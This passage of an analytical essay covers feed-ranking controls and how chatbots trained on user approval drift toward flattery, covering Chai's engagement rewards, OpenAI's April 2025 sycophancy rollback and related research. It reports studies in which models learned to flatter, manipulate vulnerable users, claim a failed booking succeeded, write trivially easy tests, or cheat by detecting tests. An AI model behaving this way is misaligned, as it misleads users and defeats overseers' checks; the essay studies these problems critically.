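In March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of noncompliance at €100,000 a day (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in this appeal, though it said it still disagreed and would argue the point in a full case. The court rejected some of Bits of Freedom's complaints, including that the small arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure. The judges thought most people would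 recognize a drop-down menu.

The group had also objected that Meta removed useful functions when people chose the alternative feed. The appeal court set this objection aside because the group hadn't tied a legal claim to it. The removed functions could matter more than the arrow, since a platform could make the switch easy to find but the alternative feed unpleasant to use.

The ruling applies only in the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only there, according to *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* by EDRi, a European digital rights organization that has campaigned on the issue. In May, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which supervises Meta under the DSA, announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) that it would examine whether the two apps steer people away from the feed that doesn't use profiling. It can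 fine a company up to 6% of its turnover. EDRi's *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026) makes a similar accusation against YouTube. Meta has taken the Dutch case to the Supreme Court, and as of late July the Commission hadn't said what a compliant switch should look like.

Platforms differ a good deal in how they let users turn off recommendation algorithms. *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide by the Finnish public fund Sitra, gives LinkedIn five out of five for usability because users can switch for a single visit or permanently. On TikTok, users have to look for the option in the settings under "Content preferences".

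### Whether anyone uses the switch

Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use these controls if they get them. The evidence from other optional tools is discouraging. Chapman and Steinberg report that often fewer than 2% of minors used safety features such as screen-time limits. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional reminder to take a break.

These figures don't prove that people are happy with the default. TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, which ruled out more effective tools. Teenagers also get less from a reminder to stop than from a different feed. Of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited for their experiment, 24% were already using the newest-first feed. Active users who agree to join a study may not be typical, but the figure suggests that a sizable minority will choose another feed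 if it is easy to reach. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends offering such choices when people sign up or after a major update, instead of leaving them in the settings.

Lawmakers can also change the default. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a user they know is a minor a feed based on that user's data. This protects children who never open the settings, but it doesn't require platforms to explain the ranked feed to anyone who keeps it.

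### Feeds built by outsiders

Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone build a feed for others to use. It introduced these custom feeds in May 2023, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server that the feed's creator runs. The server returns a ranked list of posts, and Bluesky displays them.

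How well Bluesky users can tell why they see a post depends on the feed. The SkyFeed tool lets people filter posts by patterns in their text and choose from six ways to order them. Someone who uses it to build a feed of posts containing "sourdough", newest first, knows exactly why each post is there. If a feed instead relies on another person's learned model, its subscribers know little more than Facebook users do, but they can leave the feed without leaving Bluesky.

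Many people still like learned ranking when they can choose their feed. *Bluesky* (2024) reports 39,639 custom feeds made by 18,352 users. The most-liked feed was described as "Learns what you like", though its 16,132 likes were only about 5% of the total. The default feed at the time showed the newest posts first, so the users who liked this one seem to have wanted a different order.

In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), 20 of the 21 participating feed creators rated themselves competent or expert with custom feeds. Building a custom feed is probably still a hobby for skilled users, and everyone else depends on the feeds they build.

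### Asking for a feed in plain words

Most people can say what they want from a feed, even if they will never write a filter. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), most existing controls only remove content. Researchers have been working on controls that also let people ask for content. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users instruct their recommender in ordinary language, so that a feed reflects their conscious goals as well as their habits. It also suggests that people compare feeds from different algorithms side by side.

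*PILOT* (2025) describes how people who want a different feed often have to change their behavior and hope the software registers the change, though they can rarely see whether it did. They might instead make a request such as "more woodworking, fewer celebrity quarrels", which gives them something to check the feed against. If the quarrels keep coming, they know the request isn't working, even if they know nothing about the model.

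They still wouldn't know how seriously the platform took the request. Suppose it combines predicted engagement $E$ with a measure $R$ of how well a post fits the request:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)E + \lambda R$$

The platform chooses $\lambda$, the share of the score that depends on the request. With invented numbers:

| Post | $E$ | $R$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.6$ |
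|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Woodworking lesson | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The lesson ranks first only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.43. A platform could set $\lambda$ at 0.2, still rank the quarrel first, and truthfully advertise that it listens to requests. If it judged the feature by time spent on the app, its A/B tests might well lead it to lower $\lambda$.

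### Reasons written by a language model

To explain why a particular post appeared, a question Article 27 leaves open, a platform could also have a language model write a reason for every item, such as "You're seeing this because you enjoy cycling". But a language model can write that sentence just as fluently when it is false. If the model is given only the post and a list of the user's interests, its explanation is a guess at what a sensible ranking system would have done. Mr. Gates's explanation for rejecting the cardinal's story may also have been a guess.

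Engineers can test such an explanation by running the ranking again without the supposed cause. Suppose a cycling video ranks third. They delete the cycling videos from the user's history and change nothing else. If the video drops to fortieth place, the cycling history was a real cause, but if it only drops to fourth, the explanation was probably plausible without being the real reason. The test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough, because removing one then changes nothing, so engineers would sometimes have to remove both. Outsiders can't run the test without access to the ranking system.

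A language model's explanation would be more trustworthy if the model worked from the actual scores. Google's debugging tool lists each result's score on every top-level signal, and a model could turn that list into a sentence an engineer could check. A ranker like X's Phoenix doesn't produce such a list. If a language model did the ranking and gave its own reasons, engineers would still need to test those reasons, since the model might cite a post's subject when the author's fame had made the difference. They could swap the author's name and see whether the post moved.

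Even an accurate explanation might leave out what the user most wants to know. "Because you enjoy cycling" could accurately describe the inputs to a recommendation without telling the user what the ranking was for. "Because people like you keep watching for another forty seconds after this video" could be just as true of the same recommendation, and would tell the user that the ranking was designed to keep people watching.

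## Chatbots: from imitating people to training on user approval

A ranked feed chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes a new reply each time, so editors have no pool of items to fill. A chatbot gets most of its abilities from imitating human writing, and companies then adjust its behavior with ratings and other rewards. Chai Research has described using signals from its own users in this way to make conversations longer. OpenAI has said it also used user signals in an update to ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days because the chatbot flattered people.

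### From predicted text to rewards

Training starts with a neural network learning from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", people nearly always write "Paris", so training raises the probability of that word. Software can then write at any length by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The network can continue any text plausibly, but it isn't necessarily helpful. Given a question, it might add four more, because exam papers list questions one after another.

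Next, engineers train the model on demonstrations, which are conversations with good replies, so the model is still learning to imitate. Humans or existing models write these replies, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The third stage is reinforcement learning, a form of outcome optimization. The model writes several replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. At OpenAI the score combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. As in a feed, someone has to decide how much each signal counts.

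Some of these scores come from people's opinions. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score $r$ that fits their choices. The usual formula is

$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the S-shaped curve from Google's ad model. If A scores one point higher than B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Once the reward model works, it can score millions of replies that no rater has seen.

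### Reward minus distance

A reward model is only a proxy for the raters' opinions, and a chatbot trained on nothing else may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Engineers usually prevent this by charging the chatbot for moving away from the imitating model. Training looks for the reply probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

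Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the imitating model gives reply $y$. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the two models. It is zero if they behave identically. Engineers set $\beta$, the price of each unit of distance. The best probabilities turn out to be

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

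Suppose someone shows the chatbot a weak business plan, and the imitating model gives a frank reply with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2. The frank reply earns a reward of 0 and the flattering one a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the flattering reply's probability is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which gives it a weight of 1.48, while the frank reply's weight stays at 0.8. Dividing 1.48 by the total weight of 2.28 gives the flattering reply a new probability of 0.65.

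| Chance of flattery | Average reward | Distance from the imitating model | Reward minus 0.5 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Always flattering is no better than not training at all, because the penalty for moving away from the original model cancels the extra reward. A weaker penalty would allow more flattery. The probability of the flattering reply would reach 0.93 at $\beta = 0.25$, but only 0.29 at $\beta = 2$.

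The formula can make a rare reply common, but it can't produce one that the imitating model would never give, since zero times anything is zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that started with a probability of one in a thousand and received a reward of 1 would end up at about 96% if the alternatives received 0. Flattery, threats and sales patter all start above zero because the text used to train a language model contains enough of each.

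### Chai's longer conversations

Ranking replies by hand is slow, and contractors may have to compare tens of thousands of them for a single system. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described a cheaper source of labels, the logs of a chat app. Most of them worked at Chai Research, whose app had millions of daily users talking to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company's logs already recorded which replies people had answered and which they had asked the chatbot to write again.

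The paper calls engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot. The team first trained a chatbot on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a small reward model on the conversation logs to predict whether a user would keep talking. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the software showed the user the one the reward model scored highest.

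This never changed the chatbot's own weights, but choosing among several replies has a similar effect to training. If each reply has a 20% chance of being flattering and flattery always scores highest, the chance that the user sees flattery is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

With 16 replies to choose from, it would be 97%. Irvine and colleagues found that using 16 lengthened conversations further, but each doubling of the number of replies also doubled the computation needed, and they stayed with four.

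They compared three reward models with a version that had none, giving each a separate group of new users for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention by twice as much. So even a company that only wants to keep its users has a reason not to train on conversation length alone, much as Cunningham and colleagues found for feeds. In other tests, with more data, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

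The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of a few results, but the groups were large and the main differences are well outside the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether users were better off. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back. That is a fair assumption about someone enjoying an adventure story, but by this measure a lonely person who can't put the phone down is an equal success.

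### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI had a much larger audience, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. Between May 2024 and May 2025, it released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. One of them reached all users on April 25, 2025.

The updated chatbot praised people excessively, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval".

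Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Under the reward formula, adding a thumbs signal can increase flattery even if the combined reward doesn't favor it. With the frank and flattering replies still at 0.8 and 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.5, training on a main signal that scores the flattering reply one point lower cuts flattery to about 3%. If a thumbs signal that scores it one point higher is added, the two cancel out and flattery goes back up to 20%.

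Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior. The results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran a small A/B test, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and what it called "usage patterns", and people seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a vibe check, which depends partly on "judgment and taste". Some of them said the model felt slightly off.

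The company trusted the numbers over the testers. By Sunday, the mistake was clear. That night, engineers changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, and this took about a day.

Unlike the executive Amazon overruled after its shopping-cart test, the people overruled this time were right. The A/B test missed the harm because it ended too early. Someone who hears that a weak business plan is brilliant will probably press thumbs-up, and the loss comes months after the test has ended. The company may never notice it.

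### Two explanations from OpenAI

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and mentioned thumbs data only as something it routinely used to teach its models. In a longer account on May 2, it said this update had added the thumbs reward. It also said that changes to the use of memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial alone, but might have contributed to the sycophancy in combination.

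The second explanation is more specific and probably closer to the truth, though OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company gave no results for a version without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the reward caused.

The remedies differ too. In the first post, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which would replace one measure of approval with a slower one. In the second, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's personality, even when the A/B results look good. That gives the testers' judgment an authority it lacked in April, but testers will sometimes block an update that users would have been right to like.

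### What the press reported

According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation published later that year, OpenAI tested several versions of the update, and one, labeled HH, performed best because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic and agreed with people just to keep the conversation going, but management approved it anyway.

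This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The company was explaining an embarrassing mistake, and the staff who talked to reporters may have wanted to show that they had been right. In both accounts, OpenAI went with the metrics despite some people's doubts, but the accounts differ on how clearly those people had expressed them.

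Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, also date the first warnings to March. By then, chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders were getting emails from people who had incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. The April update can't have caused those conversations, so withdrawing it would not have been enough to solve the problem.

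In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff they faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees cited in a Times report that Slashdot quotes in *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. He also said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily users before the end of the year.

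This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be addictive. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained a model on thumbs data, which measure approval, and that usage patterns were one factor it considered when deciding whether to release a version. The claim that return visits decided the matter in April comes from press reports, though it fits what the company admits. Neither OpenAI's posts nor these reports describe a training reward for minutes spent or days returned. Chai's paper does describe something like that, a reward model used to pick replies by whether people would keep talking.

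Choosing between versions of a model is a much weaker form of optimization than training. A company that picks the best of a handful of candidates can only get what one of them offers, whereas training scores an enormous number of replies and adjusts the model after each batch. Still, the choice pushes in the same direction every time, and OpenAI was making it every few months. A target for daily users isn't proof of flattery, since a more useful chatbot would also meet it, but it does make it harder to reject an update that keeps people coming back.

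### Users who reward the wrong thing

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how harmful training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could become. They started with a small, safety-trained model from Meta and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations.

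| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of an error | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of going |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user tried it and enjoyed it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree with views however extreme |

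The behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model almost never did most of these things. In the booking case, a user didn't have to be gullible to rate a lie above the truth, because the user couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Paid raters can be misled too. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions.

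When the researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If flattery raised the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 90% among 2% of users and changed nothing for the rest, the overall rate would rise only from 50% to 50.8%, and an A/B test would show a small improvement. In early 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users was ten million people.

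The 2% was a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable. The simulation also made users easy to target, because the model received a description of each one, and the researchers had asked for descriptions that implied gullibility or dependence. They conceded that their setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. Still, a chatbot that has access to earlier conversations may have similar clues about its users. OpenAI reported that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

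The attempted fixes are the more worrying part of the study. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI's plan to add a sycophancy test before each release was sensible, but models like these could pass a test of average behavior.

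Evidence from real users is more limited. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two studies that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released in March 2025. In one, researchers analyzed more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations from 4,076 people and surveyed them about how the conversations made them feel. In the other, they recruited 981 participants. Platformer saw the results as a warning to companies that build chatbots optimized for engagement, but noted that they needed further research. It is hard to tell from a survey of existing users whether a chatbot affected them or whether certain kinds of people use it more heavily.

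### Who pays for a longer conversation

A chatbot company pays for computing time on every reply, whereas showing one more post in a feed costs almost nothing. How much the company gains from longer conversations therefore depends on how it makes money. Suppose a reply costs 0.2 cents to produce. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves the company $18 after 1,000 replies but only $14 after 3,000. If the chatbot is free and each reply carries advertising worth 0.5 cents, the same increase in use raises the company's profit from $3 to $9.

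In this invented example, a company that sells advertising profits more from long conversations, while one that charges a flat fee profits more from customers who get what they need quickly and keep paying. Real incentives are less clear, because people who use a chatbot more may be less likely to cancel, and free users may become subscribers. Growth can also be worth more than profit for a while. The Khaleej Times edition of the Times investigation describes OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and the billions it needs from investors. A larger audience helps with that even if the company loses money on each user.

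The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version barred the assistant from pursuing revenue or upgrade sales for the company, under a rule that neither developers nor users can override (OpenAI, 2025). In the Spec's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and mostly wants quick coding hints and help polishing emails. A good reply compares the plans and points out that the free one may be enough.

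This rule would do little against flattery. It covers the goals an assistant pursues, but a chatbot can flatter people without aiming to keep them using it, if training has made flattering replies more probable. The October 2025 list of forbidden goals also omits time spent, though the list is explicitly incomplete.

By March 2026 the commitment had broadened to cover training as well as the assistant's goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same section as covering the company's own intentions, which are to optimize replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier is reasonable, since an hour with a good tutor is well spent, but OpenAI decides which hours were beneficial. The Spec is public, but OpenAI says it doesn't set out how the company trains models or cover the whole product, and outsiders can't look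 up how much a thumbs-up counts.

Writing a standard down also does not ensure that a model meets it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. OpenAI has since published tests that compare its models' behavior with the Spec. It reports that newer models comply better, though part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, act with care, and support human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that made people dependent on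 its approval would fail that standard.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The passage warns equally against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Instead, the model should consider how the person might respond to information they have overlooked or to a chance to think again. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it, so the model can raise that possibility and leave the decision to the sender.

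This is close to the distinction Kleinberg and colleagues drew between impulse and reflection, and it is a better target than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It is also much harder to turn into a reward, because users don't report what they would have thought on reflection. Mowshowitz, who found the new Spec broadly similar to the old one, complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, but it is harder to know what to tell someone who has spent six years on a novel, has heard the criticism, and asks only to be told that it's good.

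## Does the history of ranking predict what will happen to AI trained on human examples?

Most companies that ran feeds and ad auctions optimized what they could easily count. Their history suggests that companies will tune imitation-grounded AI toward a business metric once they can easily measure it and their revenue depends on it. Imitation-grounded AI is AI whose behavior comes mainly from learning to reproduce what people wrote, did or judged.

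Nearly every company looks at metrics before a release, so "tune" has to mean more than that. A useful form of the prediction is that the metric will shape what the system learns, or determine which version people get, even when the staff who check quality object.

### Four premises

The prediction rests on four premises:

- Training on a metric raises it further than imitating people does.
- The company can measure the metric cheaply and quickly.
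- A higher number brings in more money.
- Nobody with the power to refuse has a strong enough reason to.

The evidence for the first two is good. Yahoo's software got 30% to 60% more clicks than its editors did, and Chai lengthened conversations by up to 70% using logs it already had.

The third condition, that revenue depends on the metric, held for search ads but less clearly for YouTube, which switched to watch time even though it expected ad revenue to fall at first. So a company may adopt a metric because its managers believe it will eventually raise revenue, and the prediction could come true even where revenue doesn't yet depend on the metric.

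The fourth premise is the weakest. Swedish Radio never ranked its stories by clicks, and The New York Times adopted click predictions but let editors overrule them. Google Search is the closest case to AI trained on human examples. Most social feeds are a weaker match because they went from newest-first order to engagement ranking, so they had no imitation of human judgment to abandon. Google's engineers fitted their signals partly to the labels of paid raters and judged changes by the raters' scores. They kept that standard for at least fifteen years, even though they had more click data than any rival. Google's case is therefore evidence against the prediction.

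### Why imitation looked safer

Some AI safety researchers have proposed staying close to imitation on purpose. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that much of machine learning already worked this way, since translation software copies translators and object recognition copies the people who label pictures. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, also by Paul Christiano, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't carry out an elaborate plot unless its user would have. If the user isn't skilled enough to be worth copying, the copycat can learn from the user working with an earlier AI.

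In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research lab Ought (2022) proposed something broader. A process-based system breaks a task into steps that people understand, and Ought would have people supervise those steps directly. An outcome-based system learns as a whole from how good its final results are. Their example of a search engine shows the difference:

| Design | How engineers build the search engine |
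|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Adjust the whole system until users rate its results highly |
| Process-based | Split quality into questions, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a separate network to answer each one |
| In between | Keep the separate questions, but use user ratings to decide how much each answer counts |

Google's formula was roughly the design in between. The process-based version should be easier to understand because each part has a job that makes sense by itself. If a bad medical page ranks first, an engineer can check whether the network that judges expertise got it wrong. Stuhlmüller and Byun also wanted AI to help with questions whose outcomes take decades to arrive, such as the long-term effects of a policy. People can judge whether a system's reasoning is sound before there are any results to train it on.

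Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a narrower argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be imitating people badly, so training it to imitate them well pushes it away from such behavior. They also rebut six arguments that a hidden goal-seeking part of the system might take over anyway. Their reasoning is fairly persuasive about extinction, but it doesn't rule out flattery, because people often flatter each other and an AI that perfectly imitated a salesperson would do the same.

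### Imitation that can't match the original

Christiano concluded that the copycat idea is seriously flawed, because a machine often can't do exactly what a person does. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The robot can stack them only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks slowly. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a robot that sometimes stacks slowly is infinitely far from the person. A robot that always fails is at a distance of only

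$$\ln \frac{1}{0.05} \approx 3.0$$

The robot that imitates the demonstrations "best" therefore fails every time. The person wants it to stack the blocks slowly, which no demonstration shows.

Christiano thought the sensible response was to go back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior. A project that sets out to imitate may therefore still end up training on a score. That score comes from a person's judgment rather than from sales, but once engineers are working to raise one number, they can easily replace it with another.

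### The pull of better results

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected drift of this kind and wrote that "outcome-based optimization is an attractor". Engineers start with meaningful parts, track an overall metric, and find that they can raise it by training all the parts together. The network that rated expertise might then give high scores to any page users like, even though it keeps the same name.

They hoped a process-based system could reject such changes itself by having one component check that every other component still had a clear role. They conceded that this defense was much narrower than the pull toward outcomes. Vision and language software had also started out with structured parts, and systems trained as a whole had outperformed it.

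The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a later example. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted a model to reason better and suspected that human demonstrations would limit it to human ways of thinking, so it skipped them and rewarded correct final answers, plus a required format. The model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model's written reasoning also became harder to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. So developers will give up a little performance for legibility, much as Google's engineers did when a learned model was only about as good as their formula, but nothing in the paper suggests DeepSeek would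 have given up the jump to 77.9%.

Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an AI trained on human judgments can't discover a strategy its raters fail to appreciate. They would instead reward it for measured effects in the world, which could include exam results, health, profit, sales, visits and likes. They suggest letting each user's goals determine which measures count, so someone learning Spanish might choose exam results. But the company training the AI would still build the reward and could add visits to it.

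Supervising steps doesn't always reduce performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on judgments of each step was much more reliable in mathematics, though OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold elsewhere. DeepSeek also tried step-by-step rewards but dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether one was correct, and its model learned to exploit the rewards.

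Google DeepMind researchers tested a later form of the idea in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). They rewarded each step according to how useful an overseer expected it to be, never according to what happened afterward. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, so a company choosing between the two by training scores would have picked the worse model.

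Farquhar and colleagues admit that the method may stop a system from learning excellent strategies that people can't understand, and they don't recommend it for today's models. The method also can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply gets its reward in a single step.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects process-based supervision to severely limit what more capable systems can do. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he imagines that an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier how hot its furnace runs. The question might be excellent, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the whole project can't pick it out from a thousand similar ones. Byrnes also doubts that the steps an AI prints show the thinking behind them. He would mostly trust a system trained almost entirely by imitation, but doubts that it could do anything transformative.

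### How much a penalty holds back

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why penalizing a chatbot for moving away from a model that imitates people may not keep it close to those people. Suppose a careful accountant would never hide a loss. A model trained on the accountant's work can't be certain of that, so in an unfamiliar situation it gives hiding a loss a 1% chance. If the chatbot tuned from that model also hides losses 1% of the time, its distance from the model is zero. The accountant's distance from the model is only about 0.01, but the chatbot's distance from the accountant is infinite because it sometimes does something the accountant never would.

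Training can then make the behavior common wherever it earns a reward. More examples help less than one might hope because new situations keep turning up, as makers of self-driving cars have found. Cohen and colleagues proved their main result for an idealized learner and found signs of the same problem when training a real language model. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they had no practical way to test one.

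Engineers can also move the point from which they measure distance. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 training steps. If a company did this while rewarding approval, the effect would build up quickly. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, one round of training at $\beta = 0.5$ raised the chance of flattery from 20% to 65%. With a reset after each round, two more rounds would take it to 99%:

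$$0.20 \;\to\; 0.65 \;\to\; 0.93 \;\to\; 0.99$$

Two rounds with a reset in between have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ halved. If a company updates its chatbot every few months, starting each time from the last released version, the chatbot could drift the same way without any single update looking large.

### Passing tests and pleasing users

Like training on thumbs-up ratings, DeepSeek's training on correct answers moved away from imitating human examples, but it isn't evidence that AI companies will optimize for engagement. Companies train on correct answers because human examples run out or limit the model, and they would want to do so even without advertisers. A correct proof is also much closer to what the user needs than a pleasant conversation is.

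Tests can still reward cheating. Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly 10% of the time, and 1% of the time writes code that detects the test and prints the expected answer. Both kinds of code pass, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If training continues until nearly every program passes, about 91% of them will be honest solutions. On a harder problem that the model solves honestly only 0.1% of the time, but still cheats on 1% of the time, about 91% would be cheats. Training therefore tends to produce more cheating as problems get harder, unless the tests improve too.

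When a model cheats on a programming test, somebody eventually gets upset because the program fails when a customer uses it. Flattery pleases the person it misleads, so users are less likely to report it. DeepSeek trusted rewards for correct answers more than rewards based on preferences. It trained on correct answers for thousands of steps, but in the last stage of training R1 it used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that more might lead the model to exploit them. This gives developers a technical reason to limit training on preferences, even if they don't care about users' long-term interests.

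### What protected Google search

Several conditions may explain why Google's search engineers could keep clicks from taking over. AI companies share some of them.

| Condition | Google web search | Chatbot companies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate team earned the money | Yes, though the ads team pressed for more searches in 2019 | Mostly no, because subscribers pay for the replies themselves |
| Staff feared rare disasters | Yes | Yes |
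| Engineers could trace and repair faults | Yes, for most signals | No |
| A written standard defined quality | Yes, with about 16,000 raters | Partly, as with OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Rivals were weak | Yes | No |

The ability to repair faults probably matters most. Google's engineers could inspect their ranking formula, and they would have lost that ability with a learned ranker. A chatbot is a neural network from the start, and nobody can read it line by line, so its engineers lose little understanding by training it on approval. Training on human examples gives them a rough idea of what the system will do, since people's behavior is familiar, but it doesn't show them why the system gave a particular reply.

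AI companies fear disaster at least as much as Google did. That fear has led to more tests and a quick withdrawal at OpenAI, but the company has not given up user ratings altogether.

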